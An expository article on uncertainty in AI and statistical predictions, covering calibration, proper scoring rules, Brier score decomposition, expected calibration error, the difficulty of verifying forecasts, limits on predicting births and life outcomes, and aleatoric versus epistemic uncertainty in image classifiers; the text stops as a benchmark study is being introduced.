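# Uncertainty in AI predictions and the difficulty of verifying AI decisions

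## Probabilities from machines and how they are checked

A predictive AI system takes information about a case and returns a probability for something not yet known. It might estimate the chance of rain tomorrow from a satellite image, the chance of infection from a patient's blood results, or the chance that a certain word comes next from the first half of a sentence. Engineers build such a system by fitting a mathematical model to past cases with known outcomes. Some of the uncertainty in its forecasts comes from chance in the world and some from gaps in what the model has learned. The forecasts are hard to check because a probability of 70% is compatible with either outcome. Meteorologists faced this problem decades before machine learning, and most of the tools researchers now use to check AI forecasts come from their field.

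An invented example shows how the tools work. Over 100 days in a town, it rains on 31. Forecaster A knows only how often it rains there and gives a 31% chance of rain every morning. Forecaster B also looks at a barometer. B says 80% on 30 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. B says 10% on the other 70 days, and it rains on 7 of them.

### From a probability to a decision

A neural network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object computes a raw score for each kind. A final step, the softmax function, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) interprets such a number as the likelihood that the prediction is correct, with low values meaning the model is close to guessing and high values that it is confident. Softmax produces numbers that look like probabilities whatever the network has learned, so they may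 not match how often its predictions are correct. Checking this requires observing whether, for example, predictions given a value of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that fitted models, including neural networks, often fail this test.

Someone, or some program, then has to act on the number. Suppose a builder decides each morning whether to cover a site. Covering it on a dry day wastes 1 unit of money, and leaving it open on a wet day costs β units. If the probability of rain is p, covering has an expected cost of 1 − p and leaving the site open has an expected cost of βp. Covering is the better choice whenever

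p ≥ 1 / (1 + β).

If rain on an open site costs the builder 4 units, the threshold for covering it is a 20% chance of rain. With A's forecasts, the builder covers the site every day and wastes 69 units. With B's forecasts, the builder covers it on 30 days, wastes 6 units on those that stay dry, and loses 28 units on the seven wet days when B forecast a 10% chance of rain, for a total of 34 units.

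*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for donated kidneys, where a program must choose whether to offer an organ in the normal order or out of order. In the main results, wrongly leaving the order counts as half as bad as wrongly keeping to it (β = 0.5), so the program keeps to the order only if the probability that this is right is at least two thirds.

How much worse one kind of error is than another is a value judgement, and people disagree about it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for choosing more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant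 tumour. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. In a group of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the 10% threshold classified 578 as high risk. Of these, 164 had benign tumours, while 20 women with malignant tumours were classified as low risk. If an unnecessary operation counts as 1 and a missed cancer as 9, these errors total 344, compared with 460 if every woman had extensive surgery. The 20 misses do not by themselves show that the model's probabilities were wrong, since some misses are expected at any useful threshold.

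### Chance and ignorance

A fair coin has a 50% probability of landing heads. A person who knows no Finnish, asked whether *sade* means rain or snow, would also give each a probability of 50%. Studying earlier tosses will not improve the forecast for the coin, but the person can look up *sade* in a dictionary and learn that it means rain.

The coin is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise in the outcome itself, given the information the predictor has. The word is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge, for example because it has too little data or the wrong model. Both are common in machine learning. Valdenegro-Toro counts noisy sensors and disagreement among the people who label training images as aleatoric sources. To illustrate epistemic uncertainty, he imagines a model trained on one picture of a cat and a hundred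 of dogs. The model does passably on dogs but fails on many cats, and more pictures of cats would help.

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write the split as a sum of variances. Let y be the outcome and θ the version of the model, which the data leave partly open. Then

Var(y) = average over θ of Var(y | θ) + variance over θ of the mean of y given θ.

The average variance within each model is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the variance between the models' predictions is the epistemic part. Suppose two equally credible models both put the chance of rain at 50%. The total variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If one model instead gives 80% and the other 20%, the combined forecast is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.09 of it comes from the disagreement between the models, which better knowledge could remove. A user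 who sees only "50%" cannot tell the two situations apart. Researchers dispute whether the two parts can be reliably separated in a working system. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds that some ignorance cannot be reduced by any amount of the usual data, only by data from other sources.

Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks often call irreducible, is irreducible only given the information available. The roll of a die, the standard picture of chance, is deterministic for anyone with enough microscopic detail, as Haußmann and colleagues point out. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that measuring an additional feature of each case can remove some of the aleatoric uncertainty. Forecaster A knows only the town's rain frequency, so 31% is A's best possible forecast, and another century of rainfall records would not improve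 it. B's barometer adds information that makes a better forecast possible. The exception is quantum physics, where, on the standard theory, no further information would predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events given 70%, about 70% happen. In the notation of Chatterjee and Barber, a model is calibrated if

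E[Y | f(X)] = f(X),

where X is the description of a case, f(X) is the model's probability for it, and Y is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Among all cases that receive the same probability, the average outcome must equal that probability. A passes, having said 31% on 100 days of which 31 were wet. B passes too, since 24 out of 30 is 80% and 7 out of 70 is 10%. Both are perfectly calibrated, although A's forecasts never distinguish one day from another.

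What A lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of events that a threshold catches against the share of non-events that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half:

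AUROC = P(score of positive > score of negative) + ½ P(scores equal).

B's 31 wet and 69 dry days make 2,139 pairs of one wet and one dry day. The wet day has the higher forecast in 1,512 pairs, the forecasts tie in 585, and the dry day has the higher forecast in 42. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,512 + 292.5) / 2,139, or 0.84. All of A's pairs tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A perfect ranking would give 1.

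The AUROC depends only on how forecasts are ranked. If B divided every forecast by ten, to 8% and 1%, its AUROC would stay at 0.84, though rain would fall on 80% of the days given 8%. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would also leave its AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery. The real model's probabilities were also too low overall, though by less. Its AUROC among the 894 women was a strong 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its probabilities.

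### Why an honest forecast scores best

In the 1940s forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could improve their marks by studying the marking scheme instead of the sky. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained of "hedging" and "playing the system", and proposed a score that would leave forecasters nothing to gain from either. The modern form for events that either happen or do not is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

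Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability stated for case i, yᵢ is 1 or 0, and N is the number of cases. Lower scores are better. B's 24 wet days at 80% contribute 0.2² each and the 6 dry ones 0.8² each. The 7 wet days at 10% contribute 0.9² each and the 63 dry ones 0.1² each. The sum is 11.1, so B's score is 11.1/100 = 0.111, compared with 0.214 for A. Brier's original version also added the squared error on "no rain", so its values are twice as large. Ten actual rain forecasts that he worked through scored 0.19 on his scale. A constant forecast of 30%, the true frequency of rain in those ten cases, would have scored 0.42.

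To see why playing the system fails, suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is q but states p. The forecaster's expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p = q. A forecaster that believes 80% and reports 80% has an expected score of 0.16. Rounding up to 100% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.20, which is worse. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes.

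Some plausible measures do not give honest forecasts the best expected score. One is the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring. If the true probability is 80%, an honest forecast of 80% has an expected error of 0.32, while an exaggerated forecast of 100% has an expected error of only 0.20. Van Calster and colleagues therefore class this measure as improper. They also class classification accuracy, the share of cases on the right side of the threshold, as improper when the medically relevant threshold is not 50%, and some related measures as improper when that threshold is not the event's own frequency.

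Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the other common proper rule, the logarithmic score, which is −log of the probability given to what actually happened. It is harsher at the extremes, giving an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that then occurs. Minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood, the most popular way of fitting a probability model to data, so the same formula can be used to train a system and to evaluate it. A perfect forecaster scores best under any proper rule, but the ranking of two imperfect forecasters can depend on which rule is used, even with unlimited data.

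### Splitting the score

A single number does not tell a forecaster what to fix. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)²
- uncertainty = o(1 − o)

In these formulas, nₖ is the number of times the forecaster stated the probability pₖ, oₖ is how often the event happened in those cases, and o is the base rate, or how often the event happens in the whole population. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so its best value is zero. Resolution measures how far the forecasts sort cases into groups whose event frequencies differ from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for any forecaster.

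For B, the sum is 0 − 0.103 + 0.214 = 0.111. The table also includes the version of B who divides every forecast by ten.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| B | 0.84 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.214 | 0.111 |
| B, divided by ten | 0.84 | 0.161 | 0.103 | 0.214 | 0.272 |

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) expresses the same parts as variances, which relates them to the limits of prediction. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcome before anyone forecasts, and resolution is the part of that variance the forecasts explain. B's barometer explained 0.103 of the 0.214 variance, a little under half. The remaining 0.111 is irreducible for anyone who has only that barometer's two kinds of reading.

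Forecasters are seldom perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts can still be useful. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the rule of thumb that a forecast is useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, because it then scores better than always forecasting the base rate. *Verification of Probability Forecasts* (Ebert, 2007) applies the decomposition to 346 day-ahead rain forecasts for Tampere, Finland. The forecasts overstated the chance of rain, which fell on 16 of the 34 days given a 70% chance. But resolution was 0.060 and the reliability term was 0.025, so the Brier score was 0.145, well below the uncertainty term of 0.179, which is what always forecasting the base rate would have scored.

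The same forecasters had a Brier score of 0.037 for heavy rain. Much of the apparent improvement arises because heavy rain is rare. Its uncertainty term is only 0.054, and a forecaster can get a low score by hardly ever predicting it. Brier scores for different events therefore can't be compared directly. Ebert instead uses a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the score from always forecasting the base rate. The skill score is 0.19 for all rain and 0.31 for heavy rain.

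### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort predictions into groups by stated probability, commonly ten groups of equal width, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |average forecast in group k − observed frequency in group k|

The grouping is needed because a model may output a probability such as 0.7132 for only one case, and one case is too few to calculate a meaningful frequency for comparison.

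Both A and B have an ECE of zero, so the measure cannot show that B is the better forecaster. Optimising it alone can make forecasts worse. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for adjusting the probabilities of image classifiers after training, which had been reported as strikingly successful on the basis of calibration error. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the method cut miscalibration from 0.063 to 0.009 (with scores multiplied by 100), averaged over seven models. But the Brier score rose from 0.78 to 1.83, and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. With a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 78% to 48%. The method replaced finely graded probabilities with a few coarse values, which weakened the models' ability to tell classes apart. A smoother adjustment that Resin tested reduced miscalibration less but preserved this ability, and it had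 the best Brier score of all.

The result also depends on the grouping. Suppose a forecaster C reads the barometer the wrong way round, saying 10% on the 30 days when B says 80%, and 40% on the other 70. C's average forecast is 31%, exactly the frequency of rain. With two groups, below and above 50%, all of C's forecasts fall in the lower one and the ECE is 0. With ten groups it is 0.42. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes the general fault, which is that errors in opposite directions cancel when they share a group. Ordinary data produce smaller shifts. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found relative differences of up to about 13% between ten groups and twenty. The model's stated confidence clustered on a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a boundary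 slightly put many answers in a different group.

Small samples add noise. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 10% to 100 cases. The number of events will rarely be exactly 10. The standard error of the observed rate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03,

and about 95% of the time the rate falls within two standard errors, which is 6 percentage points either way. Anything from 4 to 16 events is unremarkable. Narrowing the range to 1 point takes some 3,600 cases. Because the ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction, this noise does not cancel. A forecaster whose true frequencies were exactly B's would typically show an ECE of about 0.04 over a fresh 100 days, from luck alone. For rare events the demand for data grows steeply, as training slides from UCAR (2018), an American consortium for atmospheric research, warn. Checking a stated risk of 1 in 1,000 to within half its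 value takes about 16,000 cases.

Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem showing that more data cannot always guarantee an accurate estimate of the squared ECE when it is defined without groups. If a model's outputs cover some interval around a value c, then any method of estimating the error will be wrong, on average, by at least c(1 − c)/2 on some distribution of cases. For c = 0.5 this is 0.125, however large the sample. The bound holds because the true frequencies might differ sharply between neighbouring probabilities. Estimation is easier for models whose errors vary smoothly. Chatterjee and Barber propose sorting the cases by stated probability, multiplying each case's error (outcome minus forecast) by its neighbour's, and averaging the products. Where forecasts are too high or too low on average, the products tend to be positive. On average the estimate does not exceed the true squared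 error, and the method requires no groups.

Even when the true ECE is zero, the probabilities are only guaranteed to be right for groups of cases, not for each case. For example, B's 70 days at 10% might consist of 35 summer days, 1 of them wet, and 35 autumn days, 6 of them wet. The 10% would be right for the 70 days together, but too high for summer and too low for autumn. Van Calster and colleagues use the term strong calibration only for probabilities that are right for every combination of inputs, which they consider unattainable in practice. A further question is what a probability means for one particular person, and criminal risk scores raise it most sharply.

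### Checking outcomes and checking the process

It rained on seven of the 70 days that B gave a 10% chance of rain, which is the number to expect if the forecasts were right. If all 70 days had stayed dry, the 10% would have looked too high. According to Ebert, an individual probability forecast is neither completely correct nor completely incorrect unless it is exactly 0% or 100%. A single outcome does provide a little evidence. Rain on one of those days is eight times as likely under a rival's forecast of 80% as under B's 10%, so it should move an observer some way towards the rival's forecast, but it cannot show that the 10% was mistaken.

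The methods described so far are all outcome verification, which checks a system by comparing its predictions or actions with what happened. It needs many cases, recorded outcomes, and future conditions that resemble the past. It can also mislead when people act on the predictions, since a doctor's response to a risk score, for example, may change what happens to the patient. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn that medical prediction models with good discrimination or calibration in use can still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. If a model gives a group of patients a poor chance and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have helped, the patients do badly and the model appears accurate. The researchers conclude that evaluators should look at the effect on treatment decisions and patients' health as well as at predictive accuracy.

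Process verification means checking which inputs a system used to reach a decision and what steps it followed. An inspector could read B's notebook, test the barometer and confirm that B applied the same rule each morning. The inspector can check a single day's forecast this way before anyone knows whether it will rain, and can find faults that outcomes hide. For example, another forecaster could match B's record exactly by watching whether a well-informed neighbour carries an umbrella. Their scores would be identical, but an inspector could see that the second method would stop working if the neighbour moved away.

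A sound process can still produce a poor probability, since the barometer may work perfectly and be a poor guide to local rain. The process is also harder to inspect in a large neural network. Engineers can log every input and multiplication, but an inspector cannot read billions of multiplications like a notebook and tell whether the network relied on the weather or on the umbrella.

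## How much chance limits the prediction of births

Forecaster B's limit was easy to calculate because the example gave the true frequency of rain for each barometer reading. Real data don't include true frequencies, so when a model predicts badly, its designers usually cannot tell how much of the error comes from chance and how much from ignorance. Births are unusual because medical researchers have measured how long couples take to conceive and how often pregnancies fail. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) uses such measurements to estimate the best score any model could reach, and compares it with the scores of 147 researchers who tried to predict births.

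### The contest

The researchers took part in PreFer ("Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands"), where they had to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child, biological or adopted, between 2021 and 2023, using information from 2020 or earlier. The organisers withheld the outcomes for about 30% of households and scored the predictions on the people in them. They never split a household between the training and test data, because one parent's outcome would reveal the other's.

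The data came from two sources. The first was the LISS panel, a survey that regularly asks a sample of Dutch households about their health, work, relationships and values, and about whether they want children. It had more than 30,000 variables, but most eligible members had dropped out by 2021–2023, which left 1,382 people with known outcomes, 987 for training and 395 for the test. The second source was the government's registers, which cover the whole population. They record incomes, jobs, education, addresses and marriages, and they link people to their relatives, neighbours and colleagues, but they don't record whether anyone wants a child. About 5.9 million people were in the age range, of whom some 4 million were available for training and more than a million for the final test.

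For the survey, 41 teams submitted 69 valid models. Access to the registers was much more restricted, and 12 teams submitted 11 models.

### Precision, recall and F1

In the registers, 15% of people had a child in the three years. A program that always predicts "no child" would therefore be right 85% of the time, and the best register model was right 87% of the time. Since accuracy barely separates the two, the organisers ranked models by the F1 score, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model identified. F1 is their harmonic mean:

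F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A program that predicts a child for everyone has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.15, so its F1 is 0.26.

The best survey model had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.66. Among the 395 people in the test, these rates correspond to 88 who had a child, 58 of whom the model identified, and 6 false alarms. F1 is twice the number of correct "child" predictions divided by the sum of predicted and actual cases, here 2 × 58 / (64 + 88) = 0.76. The best register model had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.64, which gives an F1 of 0.59. For every 1,000 people in the registers, it identified 96 of the 150 who had a child and wrongly flagged about 79 others.

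These two scores are not directly comparable, because F1 tends to be higher when the event is more common. In the survey test, 22% of people had a child, partly because incomplete answers were sometimes enough to confirm a birth but never enough to rule one out. When Sivak and colleagues retrained the survey model on a more complete sample of 1,688 people and removed births from the test until the rate was 15%, its F1 fell to 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.69. That is too close to the register model's 0.59 to show which model is better. Testing both models on the same people gave a clearer result. The survey model had the lower mean squared error, 0.09 compared with 0.12, although the register model was trained on data from over two thousand times as many people.

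Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people what they planned. A simple model that used only their stated intentions had an F1 of 0.64, and just 38% of the submitted survey models beat it. Without the questions about intentions, the best model's score dropped from 0.76 to 0.65.

### Simulating a ceiling

To find out how much of the remaining error was unavoidable, the team simulated a population in which chance was the only obstacle to prediction. The simulation had five steps.

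1. The team took 1,231 women from the survey and noted each one's age, whether she had a partner, and whether she intended to have a child within three years. Random draws from this group produced a population of 1,382 for the survey ceiling and 500,000 for the register ceiling.
2. Each simulated person received a random monthly chance of conceiving, which declined with age, and a random age of sterility. Both came from published distributions.
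3. Those with a partner and a wish for a child tried to conceive every month. Chance decided when they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a live birth, with the odds of survival depending on age.
4. People without a partner had no births. Among those with a partner but no wish for a child, the simulation assigned a few births at random to represent contraceptive failure. If such births make up a share s of all births, their number is the number of planned births × s / (1 − s).
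5. The team fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, to part of this population. The inputs were age, partnership and intention. The model's F1 on the rest of the population was the ceiling.

The model in the last step had every fact that mattered in the simulated world, so its errors came from chance alone. Replacing it with a more flexible type of model made almost no difference.

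Such errors arise because a model that has only couples' ages and intentions may make the same prediction for two couples with very different chances of conceiving. A couple who start trying in January 2021 must conceive within about 27 months to have a baby by the end of 2023. If their chance of conceiving is 20% a month, the probability that they fail is 0.8²⁷, or about 0.2%. If it is 5% a month, the probability is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, even before counting miscarriages.

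The least certain input is the share of births due to contraceptive failure. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but some of these follow from using no contraception or using it incorrectly, which may be partly predictable. The team therefore tried values from 1% to 17%. As the share rose, the ceiling fell from 0.94 to 0.86 for the survey and from 0.96 to 0.88 for the registers. At 17%, recall is at most 0.83 because the model misses all births due to random contraceptive failure.

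| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best register model | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Survey, stated intentions only | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Best survey model | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Survey ceiling, 17% contraceptive failures | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Survey ceiling, 1% contraceptive failures | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The best survey model missed 30 of the 88 people who had a child. It would have missed between 2 and 15 if its recall had matched the ceiling's. The kinds of chance in the simulation could therefore explain at most about half of the misses.

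The simulated people were also much more predictable than real ones. They had definite intentions, never changed their minds, and started trying at once with a partner who was always available. Real respondents often did not follow their stated plans. Predicting a child for those who hoped to have one within three years, and for nobody else, gave a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.58. Similar information gave far better results in the simulation, so a good part of the gap probably comes from plans that people delayed, dropped or formed later. Some of those changes are also due to luck. Sivak and colleagues think the true ceiling is probably lower than their estimate, both for this reason and because they used fairly high estimates of the monthly chance of conceiving.

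However, the simulation may overstate how much chance limits prediction. It treats all differences in fertility between people of the same age as chance, but genetic data or records of environmental exposure might reveal some of them.

### More data and larger models

If a shortage of examples were limiting the models, training them on more people should have improved their predictions. Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes. Its F1 rose from 0.50 with a sample as small as the survey's to 0.59 with about 4 million people, and most of that gain came before the first 100,000. The survey model's improvement slowed after about 1,000 people, but its curve stopped at 1,688, so it is weak evidence of how a model trained on a much larger survey would perform.

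More elaborate models did not help either. Both winning entries used gradient-boosted decision trees, an established method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. One team trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on about 19 million life histories written as sequences of events. Another turned the records into short written biographies and trained a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict births from them. Both of these teams scored 0.57. The second team had included a decision-tree model's prediction in the biographies, and it attributed most of its result to that prediction. Limits on computing time kept each biography to about three pages, and the language model was small by 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence about how well the largest current models could predict births from the full records.

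The organisers then combined entries by averaging their predictions, training a new model on those predictions, and pooling their variables, but no combination beat the best single model. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Joining the two data sources was more promising, as the F1 of a version of the survey model rose from 0.63 to 0.68 when the organisers added the register model's probabilities as an input. Part of the gain came from the registers' size and part from variables that the survey lacked, although a difference of 0.05 is uncertain in a test of this size.

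### Grades, evictions and 484 other outcomes

Births are not unusually hard to predict compared with other life outcomes. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, reported on an earlier contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The 160 teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. They had to predict six outcomes for the other half: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

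The measure was R², the proportion by which a model's squared error is lower than the error from predicting the average for everyone. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, R² is the same as the Brier skill score, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out. In the training data, 6% of families had been evicted. Predicting a 6% chance of eviction for every family gives an expected Brier score of 0.056, and a model with an R² of 0.05 lowers that to 0.054.

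A simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the winners and better than many other entries. For every outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. This could mean that the teams had found nearly all the useful information in the data, but they worked from the same variables, so they could also have missed the same things.

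Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to some of the families to find out what the models had missed. They began by splitting the expected squared error into two parts. If X is everything recorded about a person, Y the outcome and f(X) the prediction, then

expected squared error = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (f(X) − E[Y | X])².

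Irreducible error is the variation among people whose recorded data are identical. Learning error is the distance between the prediction and the true average for such people. Data on more families reduce only the learning error. More questions can reduce the irreducible error, but they may increase the learning error because each combination of answers becomes rarer. Even if an expert cut the Challenge's variables to 1,000, a model that let each pair interact would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 training families.

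The researchers then held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. On a scale from 1 to 4, the model predicted 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He had spent that term attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Another child, Bella, began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly. Both events happened after the last data that the model could use. The model predicted 3.04 for Lola, who did better, with 3.75. When she was young, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, help that the survey had not recorded. The model predicted 2.71 for Hennessey, whose grades averaged 1.25. In the survey she had said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview she described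 fights and being thrown out of the house.

These accounts give concrete examples of the sources of error, but they cannot show how much each contributes. The lead interviewers did not know the children's predicted or actual grades, which reduced the risk of leading questions. But the families knew how things had turned out, and it is easier to find a cause for bad grades afterwards. The researchers also did not test whether other children with similar experiences had unexpected grades.

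Most of the study's outcomes were hard to predict, not just those six. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age 15, using data from half of the families. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the selected model was no better than predicting the average for everyone. The most predictable outcomes were mostly stable ones, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53).

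The elaborate procedure seldom predicted much better than a regression with a single variable, and its median gain in R² was 0.01. For height the gain was 0.29, but a regression using only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine matched the elaborate procedure's R² of 0.62. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and at most 2,121 families, so larger datasets or newer models might do better. Their predictions also covered six years, which leaves more time for lives to change than the weeks or months that many practical predictions cover.

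### Whether failure to predict proves chance

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to drawing conclusions about chance from results like these. They argue that claims about predictability are "entirely conditional on information sets". A model can fail because its inputs are incomplete or badly measured, because its record of the outcome is inaccurate, or because it has the wrong formula. Yan and Rahal call an error aleatoric only if it would remain after all these faults were corrected, which is stricter than defining it relative to the predictor's information. Nobody can confirm that every fault is gone, so nobody can measure the aleatoric error. On this argument, a low score in one contest sets no limit on how well models could predict in a later contest with better data. Lola's grades, for example, might have been less surprising if the survey had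 asked who helped her family.

Lundberg and colleagues accept part of this, since their irreducible error also depends on the variables recorded and the outcome chosen. But they expect poor predictions to remain the norm for surveys that follow people over many years. Yan and Rahal think that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict, and they worry that calling them unpredictable will discourage efforts to prevent bad outcomes. Bella's case is difficult for this more optimistic view because predicting her grades when she was nine would have required predicting her father's death.

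The simulated limit on how accurately births can be predicted is based on measurements of human reproduction, and would be the same if all 147 researchers had predicted badly. It therefore avoids the weakest step in arguing that failed predictions are due to chance. The simulation gives a reason to expect errors from any model that uses only people's ages, partnerships and intentions, even if everyone kept to their plans.

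The ceiling on accuracy still depends on the information a model has. Suppose a test could reveal which couples have a 20% chance of conceiving each month and which have a 5% chance. A model with the results could give the two groups different probabilities, but it could not identify which quarter of the 5% group would fail to conceive in time. That would take data on individual cycles and cells, which Sivak and colleagues doubt anyone will ever have. They therefore describe much of the variation as probably irreducible in practice, even if not in principle.

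The limit on prediction also depends on what is being predicted. Yan and Rahal note that predicting whether someone will have a child involves a different amount of chance from predicting when. If the couple with a 5% monthly chance of conceiving had ten years instead of three, and that chance stayed the same, their probability of not conceiving in time would drop from 25% to less than 1%.

The simulation cannot explain the gap between the best survey model's 0.76 and the ceiling of 0.86 to 0.94. Health records or better questions about people's plans might close some of it. Some may come from chance in finding a partner or keeping a job. The simulation left out these kinds of chance, and no one has measurements of them comparable to those for conception.

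## Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart in image classifiers

Sivak and colleagues could estimate how much chance limits the prediction of births because medical researchers had measured conception. Nobody has comparable measurements for photographs, so designers of image classifiers try to use the models themselves to estimate how much of the uncertainty about each image comes from too little training data and how much comes from the image itself. They would then know whether to collect more training pictures or, when a photograph is too blurred to tell a cat from a dog, to ask a person to look at it.

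### Entropy and disagreement

The usual method uses an ensemble, here several networks that designers train on the same photographs from different random starting points. A cheaper substitute, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Either way, each photograph gets several sets of probabilities. The uncertainty in one set is its entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

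where the sum runs over the possible labels. Entropy is 0 bits when one label has all the probability, 1 bit for an even choice between two labels, and 3.3 bits for an even choice between ten.

Averaging the members' probabilities gives the ensemble's prediction, and the entropy of that prediction splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement between the members.

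The disagreement term is a mutual information. It measures how many bits, on average, someone would learn about the label if told which member to trust. Researchers treat it as epistemic uncertainty because better knowledge would settle which member is right. They treat the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty because it would remain even if we knew which member was right.

| Member 1, "cat" | Member 2, "cat" | Total (bits) | Average entropy, read as aleatoric | Disagreement, read as epistemic |
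|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

In every row the ensemble gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. When both members give 50%, they agree completely and the whole bit counts as aleatoric. When each is certain of a different label, neither has any uncertainty of its own and the whole bit counts as epistemic. The bottom row has the same numbers as the two rain models described earlier. Disagreement makes up 28% of their uncertainty when measured by entropy, compared with 36% when measured by variance.

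### Tests on photographs

If the split works, an image should be able to score high on one kind of uncertainty and low on the other. A blurred photograph of a common animal should have high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, and a sharp photograph of an animal missing from the training data should have the reverse. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They reimplemented nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty, twelve of which produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can split. For each of the twelve, they ranked the test images by aleatoric score and by epistemic score, and compared the two rankings.

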